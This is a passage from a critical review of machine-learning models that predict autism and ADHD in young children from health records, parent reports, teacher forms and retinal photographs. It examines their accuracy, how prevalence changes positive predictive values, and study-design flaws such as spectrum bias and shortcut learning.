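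A model's inputs can accidentally include information that would not be available at the time of screening. One model in the review predicted ADHD from Swedish registers with an AUC of 0.75, but its inputs included school subjects failed at age 16 and criminal convictions, so it could not have flagged a young child. The problem is subtler in hospital records, which often give only the day of a diagnosis. Neeley, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TEDDY*, explain that a model can then predict one diagnosis from another that a doctor entered at the same visit, which inflates its accuracy. Their model, trained on the diagnosis codes of 1.6 million patients at Texas Children's Hospital, makes each prediction before it receives any codes from that day.

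The developer also has to decide which children count as having the condition. A single diagnosis code may be an error, or may record a suspicion that a specialist later rejected. Engelhard and colleagues therefore required autism codes on two different dates, or one code from a Duke clinic specialising in neurodevelopmental disorders. Of 63,016 eligible children, 924 met this definition and another 175 had an autism code but did not. Other teams have used prescriptions, clinicians' notes or benefit payments.

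Many children leave a health system, or reach the end of a study, before anyone could have diagnosed them. The median age at diagnosis among Duke's autistic children was 5.2 years, so a three-year-old with no autism code may still receive one. The Duke team trained a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how quickly children with given characteristics receive a diagnosis. The model counts a child as undiagnosed only up to the last recorded visit, so a short record still adds information about the years it covers.

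When measuring accuracy, the team counted children as non-autistic only if their records extended to age eight. This makes the negative labels more reliable, but it excludes many non-autistic children and keeps all the autistic ones. Partly for this reason, 6.2% of the children in the main accuracy analysis were autistic, compared with 1.5% of all eligible children.

These models estimate the chance of a recorded diagnosis by a certain age, not the chance that the child is autistic or has ADHD. According to Patel, Jerskey and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, the median age at first autism diagnosis is 36 months in California and 69.5 months in parts of Texas. Two very similar children in these two places could therefore have different labels at age four, and a model trained on those labels would partly learn how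 local services work, as well as any bias in who gets diagnosed.

The Duke study has some direct evidence of this gap. A review of medical records identified autistic children whose codes did not meet the team's definition of autism. At 30 days, the model gave these children scores similar to those of non-autistic children, but by 360 days their scores were closer to those of the other autistic children. The 30-day model may have partly learned which autistic children go on to receive a coded diagnosis at Duke.

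### Autism in the first year

The Duke study included 45,080 children, of whom 924 were autistic, 10,782 had ADHD or another neurodevelopmental condition, and 33,374 had no such condition. The team trained its models on 60% of the children and tested them on the rest. At a cut-off chosen for 90% specificity, the 30-day model flagged 45.5% of the children who later received an autism diagnosis. Of the flagged children, 23.0% were autistic, a share that would be much lower in a population with the ordinary rate of autism.

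This is a strong result for babies too young to show the behaviour that defines autism, but another 11 months of records added little, and the AUC stayed at about 0.76 to 0.77 throughout the first year. At 360 days, the model flagged 38.8% of autistic children at 94.3% specificity, or 59.8% at 81.5% specificity. Engelhard and colleagues had expected a larger improvement and suggest that the useful information after the first month might be in clinicians' notes.

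The model may also be detecting developmental difficulties in general. Of the 363 autistic children in the test set, 292 had another neurodevelopmental diagnosis. The 30-day AUC for autism was 0.78 among children with no other neurodevelopmental diagnosis, 0.70 among those with one, and 0.65 among those with ADHD. A paediatrician who wants to know whether a child with developmental problems is autistic would get much less help from the score than the overall AUC suggests.

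Prediction in the first year was less accurate in an Israeli study. In *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data*, Amit, Bilu and colleagues (2024) reported AUCs of only 0.67 to 0.68 at six and nine months, no better than a model given just demographic and birth information. They wanted to find autism in seemingly healthy children, so they used growth and developmental checks instead of full medical histories and excluded babies born at 33 weeks or earlier. Duke's patients included many children with complex medical needs, whose records give a model more information in the first weeks. Prematurity alone probably does not explain Duke's result, since accuracy changed little when the Duke team removed the lightest babies.

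### Autism at two years

By the second year, the records can include observations of the child's behaviour. Nurses at about 1,000 Israeli maternal and child health clinics check children against 59 milestones, covering language, social, fine motor and gross motor skills. Amit and colleagues linked these checks for 1,187,397 children to records of a disability allowance for autistic children. The allowance is probably a better label than a single billing code, because official guidelines require both a specialist doctor and a psychologist to make an autism diagnosis. Families also have a reason to apply, because the allowance brings educational and therapeutic support.

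The team trained its models on 80% of the children and tested them on the remaining 20%. A compact model used only the milestone scores, the child's sex, and the mother's age and education. At 24 months, it had an AUC of 0.83 and a sensitivity of 45.1% at 95.0% specificity. At 36 months, the AUC was 0.87 and the sensitivity was 54.6%. Some of the autistic children already received the allowance before the age of prediction, so for them the model was identifying an existing diagnosis.

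The study also left out children under four unless they already received the allowance, which again kept young autistic children and dropped young non-autistic ones. Among children with a full four years of follow-up, sensitivity at 24 months was 41.8%. This still compares well with M-CHAT's pooled sensitivity of 40% at 95% specificity in studies that checked its results against later medical records. The comparison is indirect because the Israeli children were not screened with M-CHAT.

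Among the 0.1% of children with the highest scores at 24 months, 75.1% were autistic. This PPV is very high for a model that uses routine data, but it applies to about 57 of the 57,190 children in the test. This group included about 43 of the roughly 1,500 autistic children.

The most important result for screening is that the model performed worse in children who had shown no early signs of concern. By 24 months, about half of the autistic children in the test had no concern raised by a parent or nurse, no referral and no place in a developmental tracking programme. For children in this group, the AUC fell to 0.75 and sensitivity to 28.4% at 95% specificity. With the cut-off used for all children, the model flagged only 18.7% of the autistic children in the group. That figure is therefore a better guide than the overall 45.1% to what the model would add to a screening programme.

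A second Israeli group published two models in 2024 that used well-baby records up to age two. Their results show how much a PPV depends on the labels. *A Prediction Model of Autism Spectrum Diagnosis from Well-Baby Electronic Data* (Ben-Sasson, Guedalia and colleagues, 2024) describes the well-baby model mentioned in Arslan and Gül's review. The model flagged 144,632 children, and 874 of them (0.6%) had a recorded autism diagnosis.

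The true yield is probably higher than that, because the study counted only 1,163 of about 776,000 children as autistic. The team took its diagnoses from codes and notes in the well-baby records, and estimates that the true number is at least ten times higher. Some of the apparent false positives were therefore probably autistic children. The flagged children also had about three times the odds of a referral for developmental delay. However, parents had raised a developmental concern for 70.5% of the autistic children and 9.2% of the others, and the model used this information, so its predictions partly reflected what parents had already noticed.

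*Predicting autism traits from baby wellness records*, the group's other paper, reports that 7.3% of the children the model put in its high-likelihood group were autistic (its PPV), compared with 2.1% of all children in the study (12,846 of 604,835). This model had a lower AUC than the first one, 0.81 against 0.86, but its PPV was about 12 times as high, mainly because the study counted about 14 times as large a share of children as autistic. In both studies, autism was roughly three to four times as common among flagged children as in the whole group.

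### A model built on parents' recollections

AutMedAI uses answers from parents, although it often appears alongside health-record models. In *Machine Learning Prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder From a Minimal Set*, Rajagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained it on 28 items of medical and background history from SPARK, a US research project that enrols autistic people and their families. The team balanced the sample so that half of the 30,660 participants were autistic. The model had an AUC of 0.895, a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 82.9%.

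The most influential items included eating problems and the ages at which the child first smiled, used short phrases, spoke in longer sentences and gained bowel control. The researchers chose items that they thought parents could report before a child turned two, although many children reach the last two milestones after that. The autistic participants were more than nine years old on average, so many parents were recalling events from years earlier and already knew whether their child was autistic.

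AutMedAI was then tested on 11,936 people who had joined SPARK later, and its AUC was 0.790. This is weaker evidence than a test in an ordinary clinic because the new participants came from the same project. The drop in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. The AUC of 0.790 is exactly the average of the sensitivity (78.9%) and specificity (79.1%), which is the AUC that yes-or-no predictions would give instead of the full scores. The same average in the original test was 0.817.

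The 2,854 participants from a second collection of families, the Simons Simplex Collection, were all autistic, so the team could measure only sensitivity, which was 68.0%. Neither group resembles a general population, since 88% of the later SPARK recruits were also autistic.

### ADHD from school and medical records

Most children with ADHD receive the diagnosis after they start school. *Early identification of children with Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Liu, Talarico and colleagues, 2024) studied 23,494 kindergarten children in Alberta, Canada. It excluded 247 who already met its definition of ADHD, which was based on diagnosis codes or a history of stimulant medication. Of the remaining 23,247 children, 1,680 (7.2%) met the definition over the next four years. The definition may have been too broad, because the estimated prevalence in Ontario is 5.6%.

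The researchers combined provincial health data with the Early Development Instrument, a 103-question form that kindergarten teachers complete about each child. The best model was a plain logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. It had an AUC of 0.811, a sensitivity of 71.7% and a specificity of 77.3%. At those rates, it would have flagged about 6,100 children, about 1,200 of whom (20%) later met the definition of ADHD.

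Most of the model's accuracy came from the teachers' answers. Health data without them gave an AUC of 0.711, while the teachers' form without the health data gave 0.796. A model using only the teacher's rating of hyperactive and inattentive behaviour and the child's age and sex reached 0.750. A school system that already collects such a form would gain little accuracy by linking it to medical records, and would have to combine two sensitive datasets to do so. The final sample covered only about a third of Alberta's five- and six-year-olds, because many families, schools or districts did not take part and the team could not link every record.

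Duke's ADHD model does much better with medical records alone. *Early attention deficit hyperactivity disorder prediction from longitudinal electronic health records* (Hill, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model, which learns general patterns from a large body of data before developers adapt it to one task. The team pretrained it on the records of more than 720,000 patients, then fine-tuned it on more than 140,000 children to predict whether and when each child would receive an ADHD diagnosis, from birth to age nine.

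At age five, the model predicted ADHD diagnosis over the next four years with an AUC of 0.92. Its performance was broadly similar by sex, race, ethnicity and insurance status. ADHD was strongly associated with developmental, behavioural and psychiatric conditions already in the record. The Alberta health data left out specific mental health diagnoses and mainly recorded how many years a child had had any mental health problem, which may explain part of the gap between the AUC of 0.711 with those data and the 0.92 here.

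Duke Health's *AI Tool May Spot ADHD Years Before Children Are Diagnosed* describes the model as a way to identify children who may need closer attention from a paediatrician or an earlier referral, and stresses that the model does not make diagnoses.

### Prediction at 30 days, two years and five years

| Age at prediction | Model | Condition | How the study identified cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
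| 30 days | Engelhard and colleagues | Autism | Codes on two dates, or one from a specialist clinic | 45.5% sensitivity at 90.0% specificity |
| 24 months | Amit and colleagues | Autism | Disability allowance | AUC 0.83; 45.1% sensitivity at 95.0% specificity |
| 24 months | Ben-Sasson and colleagues | Autism | Codes or clinicians' notes | AUC 0.86; 75% sensitivity at 81% specificity |
| 5 to 6 years | Liu and colleagues | ADHD | Codes or stimulant medication | AUC 0.811; 71.7% sensitivity at 77.3% specificity |
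| 5 years | Hill and colleagues | ADHD | Diagnosis within four years | AUC 0.92 |

The rows use different labels and comparison groups, so small differences between them mean little. At 30 days of age, a baby's record mostly covers the family, the birth and early medical care. A model can use it to identify a group of babies with a raised chance of autism, but clinicians cannot confirm or rule out autism at that age. A family whose baby was flagged would have to wait a year or more for an answer.

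At age two, nurses have observed a child's language and social behaviour, and clinicians can diagnose autism accurately, so a service could act on a model's flag. Two is a poor age for predicting ADHD, because most children have not yet spent time in a classroom, the usual second setting for a diagnosis. By five, teachers and doctors have often recorded the behaviour itself, so prediction is easier but adds less to what adults already know.

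### What an AUC of 0.92 leaves open

The AUC of Duke's ADHD model is time-dependent, meaning it compares children diagnosed within four years with children not diagnosed by then. Like any AUC, it does not determine the number of false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 five-year-olds will receive a diagnosis by age nine, and the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.92 would allow the following choices, among others.

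| Specificity | Later diagnosed and flagged | Not diagnosed but flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 29% |
| 95% | 32 of 50 | 48 of 950 | 40% |

These figures are invented, not Duke's results, and a different distribution of scores could give other numbers for the same AUC. They illustrate how a model that ranks children very well can still produce more false alarms than correct flags when most children will never receive the diagnosis.

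The AUC also combines children diagnosed a few weeks after the prediction with others diagnosed almost four years later. The first group is usually easier to predict. The Texas model reached an AUC of 0.847 for ADHD when predicting just before the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared. Across 797 childhood conditions, Neeley and colleagues found a median AUC of 0.761 for predictions made in the month before the first diagnosis, 0.704 for those made one to six months before, and 0.597 for those made more than two years before. If ADHD follows the same pattern, an AUC over four years could depend heavily on children who were about to be diagnosed anyway, for whom the model would save little time.

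Children diagnosed after the four-year window count as not having ADHD. If a girl with inattentive symptoms is diagnosed at 12, a low score at five counts as a correct negative, although a service would probably regard her as missed. A high score counts as a false positive. Liu and colleagues note that their own four-year window can produce such false positives, and suggest that some of the false positives in their study may be children at raised risk.

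A high overall AUC can also come largely from children who already have developmental or behavioural diagnoses and regularly see clinicians. For them, the model might speed up a referral or help a clinic decide whom to see first. But a high AUC does not show that the model can find children nobody has worried about, and the Israeli autism model was much less accurate for that group. Developers of ADHD models could test this by reporting sensitivity and PPV separately for children with no earlier behavioural concern in the record.

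### Prospective testing

None of the papers on these models reports a prospective test, in which researchers fix the model, score children as they reach the right age and then follow them to see who receives a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues call their predictions prospective because the inputs predate the diagnosis, but the outcomes were already in the data when they built the model. Engelhard and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were working to deploy their autism models at Duke and test the effect of showing the predictions to parents and clinicians. The study of the newer ADHD model did not show that using it improves diagnosis, access to care or children's outcomes, according to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *AI model may flag ADHD years before diagnosis* (2026).

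External validation is also rare. The Duke autism team, the Israeli teams, the Alberta team and the Texas team all tested their models on children from the same data sources they used for training. Such a test cannot show whether a model depends on one system's coding habits. The Duke autism model's accuracy changed after the health system switched record software, which suggests that such dependence occurs. More encouragingly, Engelhard and colleagues cite an earlier autism model, trained on US insurance claims, that performed similarly on diagnosis records from the University of Chicago Medical Center.

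A prospective test would have to keep the scores from affecting the diagnoses. Doctors who see a high score are more likely to refer the child for an assessment, and a diagnosis is recorded only after an assessment. Flagged children would then receive more diagnoses partly because of the flag, and the model would appear more accurate than it is. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the scores during the test and offering the same assessment to all flagged children and a random sample of the others.

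## How prevalence changes what a positive result means

The two autism tools from Duke have very different PPVs. Of the toddlers SenseToKnow flagged, 40.6% were autistic, compared with 23.0% of the babies flagged by the 30-day health-record model. Most of this gap comes from the different shares of autistic children in the two test samples. If both tools kept their measured accuracy in a population where 2% of children were autistic, a flagged child would have about an 8.5% chance of being autistic with either one.

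### The formula

Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence. A share p of the children have the condition and the test flags a share Se of those, so true positives make up Se × p of the whole group. The other 1 − p do not have the condition, and the test wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of them. PPV is the true positives divided by everyone flagged:

PPV = (Se × p) ÷ [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

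The same reasoning for unflagged children gives the NPV:

NPV = [Sp × (1 − p)] ÷ [Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p]

When prevalence is low, children without the condition far outnumber those with it, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives.

Doctors often prefer an equivalent calculation that uses odds, the number of children with the condition divided by the number without it. A prevalence of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The positive likelihood ratio, Se ÷ (1 − Sp), is how many times more often the test flags a child with the condition than a child without it. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Multiplying them by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se) ÷ Sp, gives the odds after a negative result.

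The odds form of Bayes' theorem separates the test's contribution from the population's. The test contributes its positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is 87.8 ÷ 19.2, or 4.57, for SenseToKnow and 45.5 ÷ 10.0, or 4.55, for the 30-day model, so a flag from either tool raises the odds of the condition by almost the same factor.

*Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* (2026), a study of M-CHAT in children with serious complications around birth, illustrates how prevalence can outweigh accuracy. The questionnaire's likelihood ratio was about 5.5 in extremely preterm children and 9.9 in children born small for their gestational age, so a positive result raised the odds of autism more in the small-for-age group. But the PPV was higher in the extremely preterm group, 36.9% against 25.9%, because autism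 was more common there.

Both calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a tool moves to a new population. They often change, partly because of how studies recruit children, so the adjusted figures below are estimates.

### SenseToKnow in 10,000 toddlers

The 40.6% positive predictive value (PPV) comes from the comparison that excluded the 98 toddlers with delays. In that comparison, 13% of the children were autistic, and the app flagged 106 children, 43 of whom were autistic. Perochon and colleagues give an adjusted PPV of 8.8% for a prevalence of about 2%. The adjusted PPV falls to 8.2% when the toddlers with delays are included.

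The table applies the published accuracy figures to 10,000 toddlers, of whom 200 are autistic.

| Tool | Autistic, flagged | Autistic, missed | Not autistic, flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseToKnow | 176 | 24 | 1,882 | 8.5% |
| SenseToKnow with M-CHAT-R/F | 184 | 16 | 774 | 19.2% |
| Duke 30-day model | 91 | 109 | 980 | 8.5% |

At a prevalence of 2%, SenseToKnow has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 8.5%. A flagged toddler is about four times as likely to be autistic as the average toddler screened, but more than nine in ten flagged toddlers are not autistic. The paper's slightly higher PPV of 8.8% fits a prevalence of about 2.1%. The negative predictive value is 99.7%, compared with 98% for a test that flagged nobody.

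Adding the M-CHAT-R/F score cuts the number of wrongly flagged toddlers by more than half and finds eight more autistic children. The paper's own adjusted PPV for the combination is 19.7%. The true gain is probably smaller, because the questionnaire also influenced the labels. Only two of the 327 neurotypical toddlers with a questionnaire score screened positive on it, and ordinary clinics are unlikely to match that false positive rate.

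### Why the 30-day model's PPV is uncertain

The 30-day model had a PPV of 23.0% in a test group where 6.2% of the children were autistic, but only 1.5% of all eligible children were autistic. Among 10,000 children at that lower prevalence, the model would flag 68 of the 150 who are autistic and 985 who are not, for a PPV of about 6.5%.

The true figure is probably higher, because 1.5% underestimates prevalence. Engelhard and colleagues included children born as late as December 2019 and stopped collecting data in June 2021, when the youngest were about 18 months old, well below the usual age at diagnosis. The records also left out diagnoses made outside Duke's health system. Counting the 175 children whose autism codes did not meet the team's definition would raise the rate to 1.7%.

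If prevalence were 3.2%, the CDC's estimate for eight-year-olds, the PPV would be about 13%. A health service considering the model should therefore expect between one in fifteen and one in eight flagged babies to be autistic, if the model is as accurate in its own population.

### From a whole population to a referral clinic

The next table keeps each tool's accuracy fixed and changes only the prevalence. It omits the 30-day model's PPV because it is within about 0.1 percentage points of SenseToKnow's in every row.

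| Prevalence | SenseToKnow PPV | SenseToKnow with M-CHAT-R/F PPV | SenseToKnow NPV | 30-day model NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 2% | 8.5% | 19.2% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| 3% | 12.4% | 26.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 56.4% | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 93.9% | 79.4% |

If 30% of screened children were autistic, close to the share in the main Canvas Dx trial, two in three children flagged by SenseToKnow would be autistic. A clinic could reasonably use that result to decide whom to see first. If the app screened a whole population in which 2% of children were autistic, eleven of every twelve children it flagged would not be autistic.

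The clinic figure is somewhat too high. Children referred to a clinic who turn out not to be autistic often have another delay, and SenseToKnow's specificity against toddlers with other delays was only 74.6%, with a sensitivity of 80.1%. If every non-autistic child in the clinic had such a delay, the PPV at 30% prevalence would be about 57%.

Higher prevalence also makes a negative result less reassuring. In a clinic where 30% of the children were autistic, about one in five of the children the 30-day model did not flag would be autistic. A service could not safely use a test with that sensitivity to remove children from its waiting list.

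### ADHD at a higher prevalence

ADHD is more common than autism, affecting about 5% of children, so a test with the same accuracy has a higher PPV for ADHD. At that prevalence, a test with SenseToKnow's likelihood ratio would have a PPV of about 19%. The Alberta kindergarten model of Liu and colleagues is less accurate, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Among 10,000 children of whom 500 will have ADHD, it would correctly flag 359, miss 141 and wrongly flag 2,157. Its PPV would be 14%, compared with about 20% in Alberta, where the study counted 7.2% of the children as having ADHD.

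In *Predicting childhood and adolescent attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder onset*, Garcia-Argibay, Zhang-James and colleagues (2022) measured how many more ADHD cases a model misses when its cut-off is set for a higher PPV. They built the model from Swedish register data, including school results at 16, on 238,696 people, of whom 12,893 (5.4%) had ADHD. They list its accuracy at 17 cut-offs, and the table converts the results at three of these into counts per 10,000 people.

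| Cut-off | ADHD, flagged | ADHD, missed | No ADHD, flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 364 | 176 | 2,861 | 11.3% |
| 0.783 | 176 | 364 | 473 | 27.1% |
| 0.90 | 49 | 491 | 59 | 45.1% |

None of the 17 cut-offs gave a PPV of 50%. The highest came close, but it missed 91% of the people with ADHD.

A service could instead test fewer, higher-risk children, which would raise the prevalence in the tested group. In the Swedish data, Garcia-Argibay and colleagues found ADHD in 1,371 of the 3,867 people who had a parent with ADHD, or 35%. If the Alberta model kept its accuracy in such a group, its PPV would be about 63%. Part of the 35% may reflect families who already know the condition and seek an assessment sooner. Such targeted screening would leave out most children with ADHD, since only 11% of the people with ADHD in the Swedish data had a parent with a recorded diagnosis.

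### The specificity needed for a PPV of 50%

A PPV of 50% means that a test flags as many children without the condition as with it. At 2% prevalence, there are 49 non-autistic children for every autistic one, so the false positive rate has to be one forty-ninth of the sensitivity:

Sp = 1 − Se ÷ 49

At 2% prevalence and with its sensitivity of 87.8%, SenseToKnow would need a specificity of 98.2% for half of its positive results to be correct. Its developers would have to cut false positives from 1,882 per 10,000 toddlers to about 176 without missing any more autistic children. Even when almost all of the app's classifiers agreed on a toddler, the adjusted PPV was 21.9%. For ADHD at 5% prevalence, a test with the Alberta model's sensitivity would need a specificity of about 96.2% to reach the same target.

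High specificity alone does not ensure a high PPV. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for pediatric health*, a 2026 review, describes an autism model based on health records with a specificity of 98.2%, the same figure worked out above. Its sensitivity was 29.9%, so in 10,000 toddlers it would find 60 of the 200 autistic children and wrongly flag 176 others, for a PPV of 25%. A PPV of 50% at that sensitivity would require a specificity of 99.4%.

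M-CHAT-R/F came close to the target in its main validation, which tested more than 16,000 toddlers and found a sensitivity of 85%, a specificity of 99% and a PPV of 48% (cited in Arslan and Gül). *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway* (Kurmashev and Karaieva, 2026) reports much lower PPVs, 15% and 18%, for earlier versions in two large studies of routine care.

### Adding a second test

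M-CHAT-R/F reaches its high specificity in two stages, a questionnaire and then a follow-up interview. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* reports the results of each stage among 11,190 children. The questionnaire flagged 459 children, of whom 33 were diagnosed with autism, a PPV of 7%. After the interview, 105 children were still positive, including all 33 with a diagnosis, which raised the PPV to 31%.

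The interview worked well partly because the questionnaire had already raised the prevalence in the group being interviewed. In that group, 7% of the children were autistic, whereas 0.3% of all the children screened had a known diagnosis. The interview also added little work, since only 4% of families needed it.

When two tests are used in sequence, each multiplies the odds that a child has the condition by its likelihood ratio, but the second test's ratio has to be measured among children who were positive on the first. Suppose a service gave every toddler flagged by SenseToKnow a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity. If the two tests made unrelated errors, 154 autistic children and 361 others per 10,000 would still be flagged after the second, for a PPV of 30%. If the second test repeated half of the app's false positives instead of a fifth, 941 others would still be flagged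 and the PPV would be 14%. If it made exactly the same errors as the app, it would flag the same children again and the PPV would not change.

Two tests that rely on the same information make some of the same errors. A parent who misunderstands a question on one form may misunderstand a similar question on another, and a toddler who dislikes screens may look away from both an app and an eye tracker. A useful second test would draw on different information, such as a trained observer's assessment after a parent questionnaire. It would also have to perform well on children with language or general developmental delays, who are common among the false positives from many first tests.

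A service can also combine tests by referring a child who is positive on either one. This finds more autistic children but produces more false positives, and the benefit also depends on how much the tests' results overlap. *A review of screening for autism spectrum disorders in pre-school children* (2023), written for the UK National Screening Committee, describes two studies with opposite results. In one, M-CHAT with its interview found 60% of autistic children and a short observation test found 80%. Together they found all of them, but specificity fell to 90%, and the confidence intervals suggest that the study included only about five autistic children. In the other, a general developmental check found no autistic child whom M-CHAT had missed, so it only added false positives. Similarly, Kurmashev and Karaieva describe an Australian cohort in which adding M-CHAT-R/F to tiered developmental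 surveillance did not significantly improve the identification of autism.

Screening children again at a later age mainly helps find those who were missed. *Single and Repeat Screening with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers-Revised* followed toddlers at higher likelihood of autism to 36 months, whether or not they had screened positive. Repeat screening raised sensitivity from 75% to 89% and lowered specificity from 95% to 91%. At 2% prevalence, those changes would identify 28 more autistic children per 10,000 screened and wrongly flag 392 more non-autistic children, lowering the PPV from 23% to 17%.

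The PPV does not always fall with repeat screening. In another study in the UK review, it was 42% after a single screen at 18 months and 44% when children were screened again later. Signs of autism become clearer with age, so a second screen several months later gives some new information. Repeating a test a week later would correct some random errors, such as those caused by a toddler's bad mood that day, but not errors caused by a lasting trait that looks like autism on the test.

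Some families also drop out at each extra stage. The UK review found that 70% to 84% of children had complete results in the studies of two-stage questionnaires that reported completion rates. A second test can therefore lower sensitivity in practice even if it never misclassifies an autistic child.

### False positives who have other delays

Supporters of screening can reasonably reply that many "false positives" are still useful. A toddler flagged for autism may have a language delay or an intellectual disability that nobody had noticed before the assessment. In one study that Kurmashev and Karaieva cite, 18% of children who failed an autism screen were later diagnosed with autism and another 59% with a different neurodevelopmental condition. About three in four flagged children in that study therefore had a condition that a clinician might want to know about.

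In 13 studies collected by the UK review, the share of false positives with another diagnosis or a developmental concern ranged from 7% to 100%. It was 90% of 116 children in a large study of M-CHAT-R/F, but 15% of 110 children flagged for follow-up with Q-CHAT, and 7% of 15 children in a study that used M-CHAT without the interview. Age also seemed to matter. In one study the share was 48% after screening at 12 months and 81% at 18 months, although the questionnaires also differed by age. The high figures come mostly from questionnaires followed by an interview, so a developer cannot assume that they apply to a new tool.

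A child wrongly flagged for autism by SenseToKnow is probably less likely to have another delay than one wrongly flagged by M-CHAT-R/F. In the Duke sample, 20 children without autism were positive on M-CHAT-R/F, and 18 of them had a developmental or language delay. Of the 83 children whom the app wrongly flagged, only about 25 had such a delay. The comparison somewhat favours the questionnaire, because a positive score led to a full assessment that could uncover a delay, while the app's result did not. Some of the rest may have had delays that nobody found.

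Anyone who counts flagged children with other delays as successes must also count the delayed children the tool misses. When Perochon and colleagues grouped autism with other delays, SenseToKnow's AUC fell to 0.72 and its sensitivity to 53.7%, so it missed 68 of the 147 children with autism or another delay. The app is much worse at detecting developmental problems in general than at detecting autism, and a service that wanted to find all these children would do better to choose a test designed for that purpose.

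Even a broader test can have a low PPV. The Infant Toddler Checklist covers communication and development generally, and *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist* followed 1,460 children for an average of 6.5 years. Of these, 38 had a later neurodevelopmental consultation. The checklist had flagged 15 of them and 145 other children, for a PPV of 9.4%. A consultation is an imperfect measure of need, since some children with delays never see a specialist, but the checklist's broader scope did not produce a high PPV in this group.

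The reply is therefore sound for some tools but has to be tested for each one. A developer could test it by giving every flagged child a full developmental assessment and reporting how many had autism, another condition or neither. The number of children with other conditions who were already receiving help would also matter. If the proportions in the Duke sample held for 10,000 toddlers, SenseToKnow would flag about 1,900 children who were not autistic, about 1,300 of whom would have no recognised delay either.

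## How study design changes measured accuracy

A positive predictive value (PPV) calculated for a new population depends on sensitivity and specificity measured elsewhere, and study design can change both by tens of percentage points. M-CHAT-R/F had a sensitivity of 85% in its main validation study, while an earlier version of the questionnaire had a sensitivity of 38.8% when used across a large primary care network. The flaws behind such gaps mostly predate machine learning, but a model exploits them more fully than a questionnaire does because it can pick up any regularity in its data.

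### Clear-cut cases

Studies overstate a screening test's accuracy when their participants are easier to classify than the children it will be used on, an error called spectrum bias. For example, a test might flag 95% of autistic toddlers with marked signs and 50% of those with subtle ones. Researchers who recruit from a specialist clinic, where most children have marked signs, would measure a sensitivity close to 95%. In a population with equal numbers of both groups, the test would find about 73% of autistic toddlers. Measured specificity is also too high if the comparison group contains only children with no developmental concerns, because the children most likely to cause false positives are missing.

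The South Korean joint-attention model is probably an extreme example. Joint attention means sharing interest in something with another person, such as by following a pointing finger. The model had an AUC of 0.996, but its developers tested it on only 95 children, aged two to six. Arslan and Gül contrast such small studies with the largest one in their review and the one that recruited at routine well-child visits, both of which had more modest results. The model's result is some evidence that the videos contain useful information, but it gives little idea of how the model would rank an 18-month-old whose parents have noticed nothing.

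ADHD research has the same problem. *Auxiliary Diagnosis of Children With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Using Eye-Tracking and Digital Biomarkers* describes a system intended for screening in schools and communities. The system was developed and tested on 94 children with ADHD and 122 typically developing children. An ordinary classroom also includes children who are anxious, short of sleep or autistic, any of whom might do badly on an attention task.

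Models do much worse when the comparison group consists of other patients. Rajagopalan and Tammimies list a model from a Dresden hospital that had an AUC of 0.66 when it used age, gender, symptom ratings and psychological test results to separate 153 patients with ADHD from 139 without it.

### Retinal photographs and shortcut learning

Shortcut learning occurs when a model reaches the right answers through a feature of the data unrelated to the condition. If a hospital photographs all its autistic patients with a new camera and takes its control photos from an old archive, a model can score perfectly by telling the cameras apart.

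Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, tested whether models could identify autism from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They used photographs of 958 children and adolescents at Severance Hospital in Seoul, half of them autistic, and matched the groups by age and sex. On children not included in training, the models' AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all 1.00. The AUC barely changed when the team blacked out the 95% of each image that contributed least to the models' predictions. The remaining area was mostly the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that autism alters the disc, and they cite earlier studies that found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in autistic people.

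The autistic participants, however, joined the study through the psychiatry department between April and October 2022, while the controls' photographs came from the eye department's files and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Most control images had panels showing the patient's age, sex and examination date, so the team cropped the top and bottom of the images. Cropping removes the panels but not any differences in colour, sharpness or file compression, which would also extend across the optic disc.

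A shortcut explains several of the paper's results better than a biological signal does. The labels were clinical diagnoses, which are sometimes wrong, so even a true marker of autism should not match all of them. The models were also far weaker at sorting autistic participants by severity, a task in which every photograph came from the same recruitment. The AUC was 0.74 for severity on a clinician's observation scale and 0.44, worse than guessing, on a questionnaire about social behaviour. The severity results are suggestive rather than conclusive, because severity might leave no trace in the retina.

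Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single hospital, but argue that this controlled for differences in photography. That argument is weak because the archive covers 15 years. They could test whether differences in photography affected the results by checking whether the models made more mistakes on controls photographed in 2022, or by photographing new children from both groups with one camera in the same months.

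Members of the same team later applied the idea to ADHD. In *Retinal fundus imaging as biomarker for ADHD using machine learning for screening* (2025), Choi, Hong and colleagues compared 323 children with ADHD and 323 matched controls. Their models used measurements of the blood vessels and optic disc instead of the raw images, and the best had an AUC of 0.969. The ADHD Evidence Project's *The Retina as a Mirror* (2026) objects that the team recruited the children with ADHD within about six months in 2022, while the controls were eye-clinic patients photographed between 2007 and 2024. It argues that the model probably learned to tell old cameras from new ones, or children with eye problems from children without.

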